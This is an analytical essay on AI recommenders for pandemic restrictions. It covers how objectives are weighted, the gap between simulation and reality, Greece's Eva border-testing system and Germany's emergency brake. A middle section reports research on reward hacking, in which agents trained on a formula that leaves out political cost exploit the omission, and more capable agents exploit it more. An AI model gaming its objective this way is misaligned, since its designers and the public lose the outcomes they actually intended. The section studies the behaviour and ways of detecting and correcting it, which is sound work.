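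Developers can still propose weights, show what follows from each, and use invented ones in research, as Kompella and colleagues openly did. Ministers also weigh case numbers against restrictions, and the UK government did so without clearly stating its objectives. Critics can find and challenge a written weight, which is a good argument for an explicit formula, provided the public can see it. This argument does not settle which body should approve the weights.

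### Offering a choice of trade-offs

Developers can reply that they do not need to set $w$, because an official can choose from a Pareto front like the one Miikkulainen and colleagues produced. In the example, A, B and C are all on the front, because each has either fewer cases or looser restrictions than each of the others.

This is a good answer to the problem of the weight, and it can also include plans that a system minimising the weighted score would never recommend. Suppose a plan E would lead to 80,000 cases at a stringency of 35. It has fewer cases than A and looser restrictions than B, so it belongs on the front, and a cautious official might well prefer it as a compromise. Yet no value of $w$ makes it the best plan, because it beats A only when $w$ is below 1.33 and beats B only when $w$ is above 2.

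However, officials can choose freely only among the plans on the front, and the developers have already chosen its axes. Suppose a plan D would lead to 62,000 cases at a stringency of 47 and keep every school open, while plan B closes them. B is slightly better on both numbers, so the search discards D. An official who would accept 2,000 more cases to keep schools open never learns that this was possible, because the developers decided not to count schooling separately.

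Adding an axis for lost school days would bring D back. But each new axis makes it harder for one plan to beat another on every count, so the list of options grows. The Thai system found 127 efficient budgets, far more than a committee can compare carefully. Songserm and colleagues highlight one "representative compromise", and choosing which one to highlight is another value judgement.

Their system also screens options for safety, feasibility and minimum ethical standards before decision-makers see them, and it blocked 47 candidates as harmful. Some screening is sensible because it can stop a minister from choosing a dangerous plan by accident. Other plans never appear because a system has no way to propose them. Miikkulainen's list of measures, for example, leaves out masks and outdoor lessons. An official looking at a Pareto front would need to be told about both kinds of missing plan,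 because the front shows neither.

### Training agents with a cost left out

AI-safety researchers have tested what can happen when an objective omits a cost. They call the result reward hacking: an agent does well on the formula it was trained on and badly on the one its designers care about. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used Kompella's pandemic simulator for one of their tests. They trained agents on an objective that covered health and the burden of restrictions but left out political cost. They then scored the agents on a full objective that included it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, give the full formula for each simulated day:

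$$r=-10\,C-0.1\left(\frac{s}{4}\right)^{1.5}-0.02\,|\Delta s|-10\,P$$

Here $C$ is the share of the population in critical condition, $s$ is the stage of restrictions from 0 to 4, and $\Delta s$ is the change in stage since the day before. $P$ is the political cost, which the incomplete objective leaves out. $P$ applies only when restrictions go up a stage while less than 0.5% of the population is infected, critically ill or dead. It is 0.25 when that share is 0.25% and reaches 1 when the share is zero.

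Agents with larger neural networks tightened restrictions earlier than agents with smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, which the incomplete objective rewarded. But the larger agents also imposed strict measures when few signs of infection were visible, and their score on the full objective fell sharply beyond a certain network size. More random testing, which gave an agent better information, also slightly lowered its score on the full objective. An objective that included every factor but gave too little weight to health caused no such drop.

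Pan and colleagues show these scores only in graphs. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report numbers for a similar experiment in the same simulator. They started from a rule that imitated a mixture of handwritten strategies and strategies that governments had used in the pandemic. The table gives the median of five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Rule | Score on the full objective |
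|---|---|
| Imitates past strategies | −12.26 |
| Trained on the incomplete objective | −29.57 |
| Trained on the incomplete objective but kept close to past strategies (best version) | −10.24 |
| Trained on the full objective | −2.65 |

The agent trained without political cost did far worse than the past strategies it was supposed to improve on. However, this result depends heavily on the weight of 10 that the researchers gave to political cost. The formula penalises raising restrictions by one stage before anyone is infected as heavily as 100 days at the highest stage, or one day with the entire population critically ill, an equivalence few people would accept.

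The public may also need early action, as the criticism of Britain's late lockdown suggests. Pan and colleagues worry that restrictions without a visible cause could lead to unrest, and a real government would have to take that risk seriously. The experiments are good evidence that leaving a penalty out of the objective can change what an agent does, and that a more capable agent may exploit the omission more fully. But they give only weak support to the claim that the agents' plans would have been bad for the public, because the "true" objective was another formula that researchers had chosen.

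Accounts of what the agents did also differ. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports that leaving out political cost produces a rule that keeps restrictions high even when infections are low, whereas Pan and colleagues found low average restrictions. The difference matters because almost everyone would object to long lockdowns when there is little disease, while many would welcome short early ones. Readers cannot tell from the total scores which of these an agent chose.

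In the pandemic task, the incomplete and full objectives agreed fairly well about the strategies that governments had actually used, and diverged only when an agent searched for the highest score. An official who checked an incomplete objective against past policies before adopting it could therefore find nothing wrong with it.

Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compare a new rule with a trusted one. One author had labelled 13 pandemic rules, six of them as problematic. Of the three detectors they report, the best ranked a problematic rule as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88% of the time, and the worst did so 45% of the time, slightly below chance. Both figures are uncertain because there were so few rules.

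Laidlaw and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to penalise a rule for moving too far from familiar strategies:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \text{score on the incomplete objective}-\lambda\times\text{distance from past strategies}$$

The distance compares the situations that the two rules lead to, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The best version prevented the collapse and improved slightly on past strategies, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap to the rule trained on the full objective. The researchers also chose the best $\lambda$ using scores on the full objective, which a developer who had overlooked a cost could not do. One poor setting scored −58.08, about twice as bad as having no penalty.

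Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach by training a rule to do as well as possible under the worst objective that still agrees with the written one to a chosen degree. One version assumes that developers know every relevant cost and are unsure only about the weights. This version can show which weights would make a rule look worst, which would help an official reviewing the rule. But it did less well when the researchers tested it with costs it had not seen in training, so uncertainty about a weight is easier to deal with than a cost that developers overlooked.

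### Learning the weights from people and from past decisions

Developers can try to infer weights from people's preferences instead of writing them down. The repair method of Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill starts with a faulty objective, has a judge choose between pairs of simulated epidemics, and corrects the objective wherever it conflicts with the judge's choices. In the pandemic task, the corrected objective produced a better rule than the strategies it started from. But the judge was a program that applied the full objective with some random error. Real officials would disagree with one another, and the experiment does not address whose preferences should prevail.

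The 2026 method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues needs no simulator. It asks about imagined epidemics, each summarised in a few numbers such as critical cases and strictness. After 2,000 simulated answers, it recovered an objective whose ranking of epidemics had a correlation of 0.94 with the original when there was no political cost, and of 0.73 when there was. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.)

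Asking a language model to write the formula directly worked much less well for the objective that included political cost, even with a very detailed description. Officials therefore cannot assume that a clear statement of their priorities will produce a matching objective. They also need to write the statement carefully. One test description, written by a language model imitating a human stakeholder, includes the instruction "Be very hesitant to increase restrictions if the infection rate is currently low." This seemingly prudent instruction favours waiting in the first weeks of an epidemic, when the infection rate is still low.

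Designers can also infer the weights given to health and economic results in a policy's score from past government decisions. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) did this in a simulation of American state and federal policy during the pandemic, as part of the AI Economist, a project at the software company Salesforce. The approach is appealing because elected governments made those decisions, which seems to give the weights some public authority.

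In the earlier example, if a government knew all the figures for plans A, B and C and chose B, its $w$ must have been between 0.57 and 1.6. But this inference depends on what the government believed. If ministers thought plan A would lead to 300,000 cases rather than 100,000, their preference for B over A shows only that $w$ was below 9.6. An analyst who used the correct figures would mistake the ministers' error about the epidemic for a strong dislike of disease.

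Trott and colleagues report that their trained policies did better than the real ones on the objective inferred from governments' choices. But those choices are a reliable guide to governments' standards only if governments were already choosing the best available policies by those standards, and in that case there should have been little room for improvement.

Past choices may also have been mistakes. Weights inferred from British decisions, for example, would undervalue the harm to vulnerable people that ministers neglected. The same method would treat the late lockdown of March 2020 as a deliberate preference for one more week of looser restrictions, when it was partly the result of poor data.

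## What training in a simulator can and cannot show

Even if everyone agreed on the objective, a recommender would still have learned its decision rule from simulated epidemics. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a rule performs in its simulator and how it would perform in the world. Officials cannot measure this gap for a rule that no government has used, but they can estimate it by examining the simulator's assumptions and testing the rule under more realistic conditions.

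Developers who cannot experiment on a real population can train a rule in a simulator or on records of past measures. Most choose simulators, according to *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025). *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026), a review of 19 studies, describes the same pattern, although one of the systems it covers, Eva, learned from real tests of travellers at the Greek border. Every simulator leaves something out. Those that follow individual people need a lot of computing power to run for a whole country, while many SEIR-type models, which need less, assume that everyone mixes evenly. In many studies, the rule can only turn a lockdown or a school closure on or off.

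### When public caution fades

A wrong assumption about the public can be enough to make a rule fail. In the version of Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's simulated city where people respond to the epidemic, the reproduction number in the early months is

$$R=2\times(1-0.8\,G)\times\frac{1}{1+0.0005\,C}$$

Here $G$ is the level of business restrictions, from 0 to 1, and $C$ is the number of new cases a day. The last factor represents public caution. At 1,000 cases a day it equals two-thirds, so people's own behaviour removes a third of transmission. The table gives R at that case count for four levels of restriction.

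| Business restrictions ($G$) | R while people are cautious | R once caution has faded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.63 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If a developer trains a rule in this simulator to hold cases at 1,000 a day with as few restrictions as possible, the rule will learn to set $G$ at about 0.31. This setting looks safe in the simulator because any rise in cases makes people more careful, which brings R back down. But the formula assumes that people never tire of being careful. If they do, the same restrictions give an R of 1.5, and cases double about every three weeks. Holding cases steady would then require a $G$ of about 0.63, which is twice as strict.

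A rule trained in the version without public caution would make the opposite mistake, setting restrictions at 0.63 from the start when 0.31 would have been enough to keep cases steady.

Past data may not show which version is right, because caution and restrictions can lower transmission at the same time. If developers credit restrictions of 0.31 with the entire drop in R from 2 to 1, their simulator will show the restrictions removing half of transmission, when they removed only a quarter.

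The simulated mayor also received accurate case counts every week, whereas Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan acknowledge that real counts arrive late and contain errors. When R is 2, a week-old count is about a third too low.

### Learning from what governments did

Training on historical records avoids some of these invented assumptions, but governments did not choose their measures at random. Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, trained a reinforcement-learning agent on daily COVID-19 data from 186 countries. Every seven days the agent received seven figures: the numbers of confirmed cases, recoveries and deaths, the growth rate of each, and the size of the population. It then chose one of three levels of lockdown (none, limits on public gatherings, or nationwide) and one of three levels of travel restriction (none,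 suspended flights, or closed borders). Its reward was

$$r=\text{decrease in infections}+0.5\times\text{decrease in deaths}+0.5\times\text{increase in recoveries}$$

The weights are in the ratio 2:1:1, so a death counts half as much as an infection. The formula has no term for the cost of restrictions.

Abdollahi and colleagues kept a fifth of the data out of training and used it to compare the agent with governments. They simulated both the governments' measures and the agent's from the same starting conditions. After 100 weeks, the agent's total reward was about 12.5% of the population, against 9.5% for governments. The agent combined a moderate lockdown with moderate travel restrictions 57% of the time and used moderate travel restrictions alone 41% of the time. It never chose a strict lockdown. Governments had neither kind of measure in force 57% of the time. Abdollahi and colleagues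 conclude that the agent took a more balanced approach than governments, which they describe as swinging between inaction and strict enforcement.

The absence of strict lockdowns is odd because the agent isn't penalized for restrictions. It has no reason to prefer moderate ones unless strict lockdowns appear to make epidemics worse. One possible explanation is confounding, where another factor influences both the measure and the outcome. Governments tended to lock down when an epidemic was already growing quickly. Suppose strict lockdowns always halve weekly growth in cases. In one country, cases would have doubled in a week, but the government locks down and they rise by 50%. In another country, where the epidemic is growing more slowly and measures are moderate, they rise by 10%. The records then link strict lockdowns with faster growth, even though the lockdown slowed it.

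Abdollahi and colleagues did not test this explanation, which is inferred from the study's design. The agent received growth rates, so it could partly allow for each epidemic's severity. But governments also acted on information that was not among the seven figures, and the researchers acknowledge that their agent may have missed significant factors of this kind. They had also removed population density, average age and national income, among other variables, from the data to match the simulator in their second experiment.

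The reward formula suggests another possible explanation, though this is also an inference. If "infections" means people currently infected, the agent loses one point when someone catches the virus, then regains it and gains another half point when that person recovers. It gains nothing for someone who never catches the virus, so it could score well by letting many people become infected and recover. It is unclear whether this happened, because the paper describes these terms sometimes as numbers of people and sometimes as rates.

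The comparison with governments has other weaknesses. The paper does not explain how Abdollahi and colleagues determined, in the first experiment, what would have followed a measure that a country did not take. They point out that the agent learned from complete records, whereas governments faced a new disease without such records. They also note that governments used many other measures and faced economic and political limits. They present the result as performance in a "stylized framework", and a lead of three percentage points on this formula does not support a stronger claim.

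### Scoring a rule with the model that trained it

In their second experiment, Abdollahi and colleagues trained an agent in an SEIR-type simulator that also counts deaths. Infections and deaths fell as training went on, so the agent had learned to control the simulated epidemic. The evaluation is circular because the researchers used the same simulator to train and score the agent. They warn that such an agent may learn quirks of the simulation that have no counterpart in a real epidemic.

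Searching for the best plan makes this problem worse. Suppose ten measures each cut transmission by 20%, but a simulator's estimates range from 10% to 30% because of random error. An algorithm looking for the most effective measure will choose the one with an estimate of 30%, and a government that adopts it will cut transmission by only 20%. The more options the algorithm searches, the more likely it is to find one whose effect the simulator greatly overestimates.

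Memon and colleagues recognised this risk in their work on EpiWorld. They had scored six methods in the same learned world model used to optimise them, so they reran all six in the SEIR simulator that had generated their artificial COVID-19 data. The ranking stayed the same, and the full system cut hospitalisations by 25.5% in the simulator, compared with 22.0% in the world model. This is good evidence that the system's gains did not merely come from faults in the world model. However, the world model was trained on data from this simulator, so both could contain the same mistaken assumptions about the disease or the public. They could not run the check on real American data, where EpiWorld achieved its largest reduction, because no simulator generated those data.

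Comparing simulated results with real ones can also mislead. Shi and colleagues report that their agents' travel plans led to 39.0% fewer infections than actually occurred. But if a simulator predicts 20% too few infections even when given the measures that governments really took, a plan that changes nothing will seem to prevent a fifth of infections. It is fairer to compare a plan with the real measures run through the same simulator. In Shi and colleagues' tests, random changes to travel did worse than the real policies. This suggests that their simulator does not make every plan look good, but it does not show how much of the 39.0% reduction is real.

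Even when the same model projects both plans, the difference between them can be small compared with the model's errors. In an example from Memon and colleagues, set in Ohio during the Delta wave, the world model was given the state's actual measures and missed the recorded figures by an average of 1.56 per 100,000 people. The agent's plan lowered the projected peak in hospital burden by about the same amount, 1.68 per 100,000. Some of the error probably affects both projections equally and cancels out, but nobody can tell how much.

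Historical data cannot fully solve this problem, because the record no longer applies once a rule departs from what the government did. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* describes a test based on intensive-care data from England, in which a learned rule makes a new decision every ten days for 300 days. Its choices often differ from the government's, so the researchers had to generate the intensive-care numbers that would have followed. Bartl similarly argues that the evidence for pandemic simulations in general rests on plausibility, not measurement.

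### Late action, new diseases and public reactions

Some plans fail badly when a simulator is only slightly wrong. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) worked out how to keep the peak number of infectious people as low as possible using a measure that a society can sustain only for a limited time. The best plan first holds R at exactly 1, so that the number of infectious people stays constant while immunity builds up, and then stops all transmission for the remaining days. No government could do this precisely, but a fixed restriction does almost as well if it has the right strictness and starts at the right time. For a disease like COVID-19 with an initial R of 3, 28 days of either plan cuts the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%.

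Starting a week late removes almost all of this benefit. The best starting date falls in a period of rapid growth, because the plan lets some people become infected now to reduce cases later. A short delay therefore leads to many more infections. Starting a week early is also harmful, since cases surge again after the measure ends. But this second wave is slower and smaller than the wave a late start allows, and officials have time to correct their mistake. Morris and colleagues conclude that a robust response has to be strong, early and ideally sustained. They also propose adding a weak, long-lasting measure, which slows growth and so makes errors in timing less harmful.

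Morris and colleagues studied mathematically optimal plans, not learned recommenders. Still, a recommender trained on accurate and immediate case counts may well learn a similar plan, because waiting until the last safe day earns a higher reward than acting a week earlier. In a real outbreak, where counts arrive late and R is uncertain, that day may already have passed. Developers could reduce the risk by adding realistic delays and errors to the simulated data.

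A new disease can also make a learned rule unsuitable. In Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan's simulated city, closing all businesses removes 80% of transmission, which is enough to stop a disease with an initial R of 2 but not one with an initial R above 5. A rule trained only on the first disease has not been trained on an epidemic that business closures cannot stop. The speed of the disease also matters. If each stage of infection lasted half as long and R stayed at 2, cases would more than double in a week instead of growing by half. EpiWorld's lessons from the Omicron wave led to worse outcomes in a simulated first wave, which suggests that even a different phase of the same pandemic can cause problems.

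Publishing recommendations and forecasts may also change the behaviour they depend on. Suppose the city has 1,000 cases a day and restrictions of 0.31, and the government publishes a forecast of 2,000. If people respond to the forecast as they would to actual cases, their caution halves transmission and R falls to 0.75, so cases fall and the forecast turns out to be wrong because people believed it. A published recommendation could also reduce transmission, or increase it if people rush to see friends before an expected closure. A simulator fitted to a period without a public recommender includes neither reaction. If developers later retrain the rule on the new data, they may credit the restrictions with a fall in cases that the announcement caused.

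### Acting on a weakly tested model

Governments have already had to decide whether to act on a model that nobody had tested well. On 16 March 2020, the Imperial College team published Report 9, which gave projections for Britain and the United States. Its simulator, CovidSim, follows individual people, and researchers had originally developed it for a flu outbreak in Southeast Asia. People chose which strategies to compare, so CovidSim was not a recommender. Report 9 projected that Britain's existing approach would exceed hospital capacity several times over, and it urged the government to bring R below 1. On 18 March, SAGE recommended closing schools. By 23 March, the government had adopted the other main recommendations.

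Brennan, Surprenant and Winsberg (2020), in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis*, argue that governments did not meet the standard of evidence that lockdowns require. Their longer summary, on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2020), gives three main reasons: the data and models were poor, the stakes were extremely high, and liberal democracies treat freedom as the default, so a greater restriction needs a stronger justification. They accept that lockdowns can be justified in theory. They decline to say exactly how much evidence would have been enough, arguing only that governments fell below any plausible standard.

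The three philosophers agree that, on costs and benefits alone, the poor evidence made staying open as hard to justify as locking down. But they hold that a liberal state has to justify restricting people, not leaving them alone.

White, van Basshuysen and Frisch (2021), in *When is Lockdown Justified?*, defend the first lockdowns in Britain and similar affluent countries. They agree that liberty is normally the default, but argue that two features of March 2020 weakened the usual demands for justifying restrictions. First, ordinary activity exposed other people to a serious risk, and those in most danger gained little from a general freedom to mix. Second, the danger was imminent, so waiting for better evidence could have meant losing the chance to act on it. They compare the first lockdown to holding a suspect for 24 hours before bringing charges. A short detention needs less evidence than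 a long one, but the authorities must find more to extend it.

White and colleagues also argue that critics expected too much of the models, partly by treating Report 9's worst-case projection as a forecast. They say that rough estimates were enough to choose between strategies. They cite an analysis that found CovidSim was especially sensitive to three inputs: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before cases isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing. Even so, changing those inputs was very likely to give results of the same order of magnitude.

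In the later debate over lockdowns, Winsberg, Brennan and Surprenant (2021) object in *This Paper Attacks a Strawman but the Strawman Wins* that their opponents had misread them. As van Basshuysen and White describe the dispute, these critics distinguish the claim that leaders failed to meet their burden of proof from the claim that the lockdowns were unjustified. The same distinction applies to a recommender, which could propose the right closure when officials had no good reason to trust it. One success would not prove that they should trust it next time.

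White and colleagues have the better argument about Britain's decision in mid-March 2020, because a rough projection was enough warning that hospitals would be overwhelmed. If a model projects 500,000 deaths without strong measures and 50,000 with them, either or both figures could be wrong by a factor of three and strong measures would still save lives.

This defence does not cover many of a learned recommender's choices, because they depend on much smaller differences. If a model projects 50,000 deaths when schools close and 52,000 when restaurants close instead, an error of 5% can reverse the ranking. An official could reasonably accept the model's projection that hospitals will fill up but reject its ranking of school and restaurant closures.

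A learned recommender can also make the assumptions harder to examine. Readers of Report 9 could compare its projections for several strategies, but a recommender may present only the plan that scored best, and testing how that plan depends on an uncertain input may require retraining the recommender. Urgency is also a weaker excuse for developers than it was for the Imperial team, which had weeks to study a new virus. Developers have years between pandemics to test a recommender, although they cannot know in advance what the next virus will be like.

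### Testing a recommender before relying on it

Developers can use that time to find out where a rule is likely to fail. One method is to combine several models in an ensemble. O'Sullivan, Hupert and colleagues (2023), in *Pandemic Resilience*, combined a neural network with two other kinds of epidemic model and used an evolutionary algorithm to fit them to the data. They report that this cut average prediction errors by at least 50% compared with the individual models. Ensembles often help because the models' different mistakes partly cancel out, but models that learn from the same data can also share a mistake. Accurate forecasts under the measures governments used are also only indirect evidence about measures nobody tried.

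Disagreement within an ensemble can be a sign that a forecast is inaccurate. Memon and colleagues trained five copies of their world model from different random starting points. The more the copies disagreed, the less accurate their forecasts tended to be (rank correlation 0.83). However, the ranges that should have contained the true outcome 95% of the time did so only about 68% of the time. An official could therefore use the disagreement to decide which forecasts to trust least, but not to estimate how wrong they might be.

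Developers can also train a rule across many simulators so that it does not depend on one set of assumptions. The rule will still depend heavily on how they combine the results. In the city with 1,000 cases a day, suppose a developer thinks public caution is as likely to fade as to last. A rule that aims for an average R of 1 would set restrictions at 0.5. R would then be 0.8 if caution lasts and 1.2 if it fades, so the epidemic would grow in one of the two situations the rule was trained on. A rule designed for the worse case would set restrictions at 0.63, and would close more businesses than necessary if people stayed careful.

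A rule that adjusts as evidence arrives may do better than either fixed setting. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control* describes a system that updates its model of the epidemic from new intensive-care figures. But the system can adjust only the features its model includes. Training on many simulators has the same limitation. If none of them allows for people getting tired of restrictions, training on all of them will not prepare a rule for it.

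Testing on outbreaks that developers kept out of training is a stricter check. Memon and colleagues compared their world model with an older forecasting method on artificial COVID-19 data. Under familiar conditions, the two had almost the same error at the peak of the epidemic, 0.063 and 0.062 on the researchers' scale. Under unfamiliar conditions, the errors rose to 0.210 for the world model and 0.558 for the older method, a difference that a test on familiar data alone would not have shown.

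The available data limit how demanding a held-out test can be. Memon and colleagues held out states, periods and combinations of measures, but did not test on a new disease. Few pandemics have left detailed records, and 50 states in the same wave are not 50 independent tests. Researchers also have no agreed way to score the rules themselves. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that comparing rewards is not enough and proposes metrics drawn from public health, but tests them in only one model of a small community.

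A silent trial comes closer to real use without putting anyone at risk. The tool receives live data and records its recommendations, while officials decide without seeing them. This would reveal problems that a historical test can hide. For example, Shi and colleagues' agents rely on future travel figures. Developers would also learn whether late or revised case counts make recommendations swing from week to week. O'Sullivan and colleagues urge governments to test the whole decision-support system before an emergency, including its response to simulated new variants. A silent trial during an ordinary flu season could add live data to such an exercise.

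Silent trials cannot show whether the tool's advice was better than the officials' decisions. If officials happen to choose the measure the tool recommended, developers can compare its projection with what happens next, but if they choose a different one, the effect of the recommended measure is never observed. For example, if the tool recommends closing schools on Monday and the minister waits a week, nobody learns how many infections the earlier closure would have prevented. A silent trial also cannot show how the minister would have responded to the recommendation, because the minister never sees it.

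## When a recommendation becomes a decision

Once officials see a tool's recommendations, a lot depends on what happens if they do nothing. Schools stay open if a minister ignores a forecast, but if a law closes them whenever cases pass a set level, they close even if the minister has not yet decided what to do. The table lists five roles a system can play, from weakest to strongest.

| Role | Example | What a person still decides |
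|---|---|---|
| Informs | Projects hospital admissions with schools open and with schools closed | Which measures to consider, how to weigh them, and whether to act |
| Ranks options | Lists ten plans from best to worst | Which plan to adopt, if any |
| Proposes a default | Schedules a school closure for Monday unless the minister cancels it | Whether to step in before Monday |
| Triggers a measure | Brings a closure into force once cases pass a set level | In advance, the measure and the level; later, whether to change or suspend the rule |
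| Carries out a measure | Picks which travellers to test at the border | The budget, the limits, and when to switch the system off |

When a system only informs or ranks options, nothing happens until somebody acts. A default takes effect unless somebody cancels it. If a closure is the default, the minister keeps full power to cancel it but has to notice it in time and justify cancelling it, and people tend to accept defaults anyway. With an automatic trigger, legislators or officials decide earlier, when they write the rule, without knowing exactly what situation it will apply to. A system that carries out measures itself usually makes too many small choices for anyone to approve one by one.

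One system can have different roles in different decisions, as happened in Greece in 2020.

### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020 the European Union was asking its members to reopen to non-essential travel, but Greece could test only a fraction of arriving travellers. According to the Nature editorial *Greece used AI to curb COVID*, Kimon Drakopoulos, a Greek-born operations researcher at the University of Southern California, e-mailed the prime minister to offer advice and had a reply within hours. He and his colleagues then built Eva, a reinforcement-learning system that chose which travellers to test for COVID-19. Testing and border controls are both non-pharmaceutical interventions, so Eva is a real case of a government using a learned system to apply them, although choosing whom to test is a much narrower task than deciding when to close schools.

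Eva ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 30 October 2020. In August and September it processed forms from about 41,830 households a day, and Greece carried out about 5,400 tests a day, which covered some 17% of arrivals. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe a daily cycle:

1. Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving their place of origin, age group and gender.
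2. Eva sorted them into types and estimated what share of each type was infected, using about two weeks of its own test results. In practice a type was a country or, in a few cases, a region.
3. Eva divided the day's tests among the types. Health officials had set the number available at each point of entry.
4. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva updated its estimates.

Learning from real travellers was difficult because only about two in 1,000 tested positive, and some countries sent very few people. One infected traveller among 50 would suggest a rate of 2%, which could easily be chance. Eva dealt with this by pulling each estimate towards the average for all types:

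$$\text{estimate}=\frac{m}{m+n}\times\text{average rate}+\frac{n}{m+n}\times\text{observed rate}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recent tests for that type, and $m$, which Eva calculated from the data, sets how much weight the average rate gets. If $m$ were 200 and the average rate 0.2%, one positive in 50 tests, an observed rate of 2%, would give an estimate of about 0.6%. A hundred positives in 5,000 tests, also 2%, would give 1.9%.

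Eva also used some tests on traveler types whose estimates were moderate but uncertain. Otherwise it would have stopped collecting data on them and missed a sudden outbreak. Some officials at first thought these tests were wasteful, so the designers added a chart to the officials' dashboards that showed each estimate with its margin of error. Officials could then see which countries might be riskier than they looked.

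In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain why they wanted reasoning that officials could follow. They needed the trust of people who mostly had no technical training, and epidemiologists had to be able to spot strange results. They also tried a standard machine-learning method whose workings are harder to inspect. They trained it on 67,154 records, then added one invented infected traveller and trained it again. The resulting changes in countries' estimates ranged from −81% to +504%. The 81% fall was for a country the invented traveller did not come from, and its original estimate was above 3%, high enough to prompt talks about travel restrictions.

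Bastani and colleagues estimate that in the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have with the same number of tests. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as targeting based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have. In October, fewer travellers arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, so the advantage over random testing fell to a factor of 1.36.

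These estimates describe something that did not happen, but they are better supported than most simulated results. Suppose Eva tested half the arrivals from one country and found ten infected people. About 20 had probably arrived, so random testing of 17% would have caught three or four. This calculation does not require simulating an epidemic, because testing one traveller does not change whether another is already infected. It would not work for school closures, because they change the course of the epidemic.

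Eva's designers evaluated the system themselves and published the number of infections only on a relative scale. If two in every 1,000 of its tests were positive, Eva would have found roughly eleven infected travellers a day from 5,400 tests, compared with about six for random testing. The estimate counts infections found at the border, not those prevented inside Greece, which had returned to lockdown by the end of October.

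Eva selected travellers for testing without anyone approving its choices. These choices restricted people, because those selected had to isolate for a day or two until their results came back. Officials kept control of the weightier decision of whether to "grey-list" a country. Travellers from a grey-listed country needed a negative test before departure, which cut non-essential travel from there by about 39%.

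For grey-listing, Eva only identified candidates. An infection estimate above 0.5% typically led to a discussion with the government's COVID-19 taskforce, and the prime minister's office reviewed and authorised the result. Greece grey-listed ten countries. The designers could in theory have calculated an ideal cut-off, but officials found it hard to say how much lost travel an avoided infection was worth, and they wanted to be able to consider other factors. Travel rules are also diplomatically sensitive, and an infection estimate does not reflect that.

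Eva's estimates still made a difference, because published case counts typically lagged about nine days behind infections among travellers. Bastani and colleagues estimate that early grey-listing kept out further infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught. The gain from targeted testing over random testing was about 46% of that same number. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the small automated decisions about whom to test, and officials gave up little of it by keeping the grey-listing decision for themselves.

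### Germany's emergency brake

In the spring of 2021, Germany tied severe restrictions to a single number, the local infection rate, without using a learned system. Parliament wrote this "federal emergency brake" into statute, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions* (2021) describes how it worked. If a city or district's seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row, restrictions began there two days later. A household could meet only one other person, along with that person's young children, and most people had to stay home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The brake was lifted after five working days in a row below 100. Schools had to close fully above a separate threshold of 165. The law took effect on 23 April, and its restrictions expired on 30 June.

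Under Germany's 2021 "emergency brake" law, curfews took effect without an official's order. If a district's weekly infections passed 100 per 100,000 residents on a Monday and stayed above that level through Wednesday, the curfew began on Friday, even if the mayor disagreed. Parliament wanted an automatic rule because the German states had agreed on measures with one another and then applied them unevenly.

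People still made decisions under the rule. Local authorities interpreted the exemptions and enforced the restrictions. The federal government could ease the restrictions for vaccinated and recovered people, and did so on 8 May.

Opponents immediately challenged the brake in court. On 5 May the Federal Constitutional Court declined to suspend the curfew, but stressed that this did not settle whether the curfew was lawful (*Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews*, 2021). It rejected the complaints in November. In its full order, the Federal Constitutional Court (2021) accepted that a rule of this kind leaves less room for individual circumstances than case-by-case decisions. But it reasoned that little of that room was lost, because the realistic alternative in an epidemic was a government ordinance, which would also have applied to everyone. It also held that parliament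 was entitled to link the restrictions to the infection rate and to set the threshold at 100. The rate gave the earliest warning of pressure on hospitals, and the public could look it up every day.

The judges also said that the longer a measure lasts, the less a legislature may rely on its original uncertain prediction if it could have obtained better evidence. The Federal Constitutional Court's *School closures were permissible on the basis of the information available* (2021) calls the closures' short duration essential. The judges expected closures to lose their justification gradually once everyone eligible had been offered a vaccine.

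The rulings do not show that 100 was the right threshold. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-liberties group, objects that the court asked only whether parliament's assessment was justifiable, and that many things seem justifiable in a pandemic. That is a fair description of the court's test, which a poorly chosen threshold could also have passed.

The rulings also give little support for a learned trigger. The judges found the brake clear enough partly because people could foresee when it would apply. A café owner could check the local rate and see a closure coming. If the trigger were a neural network using 21 days of case growth, the owner and the legislators who had voted for it would both have to wait for its output.

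### Austin's staged alerts

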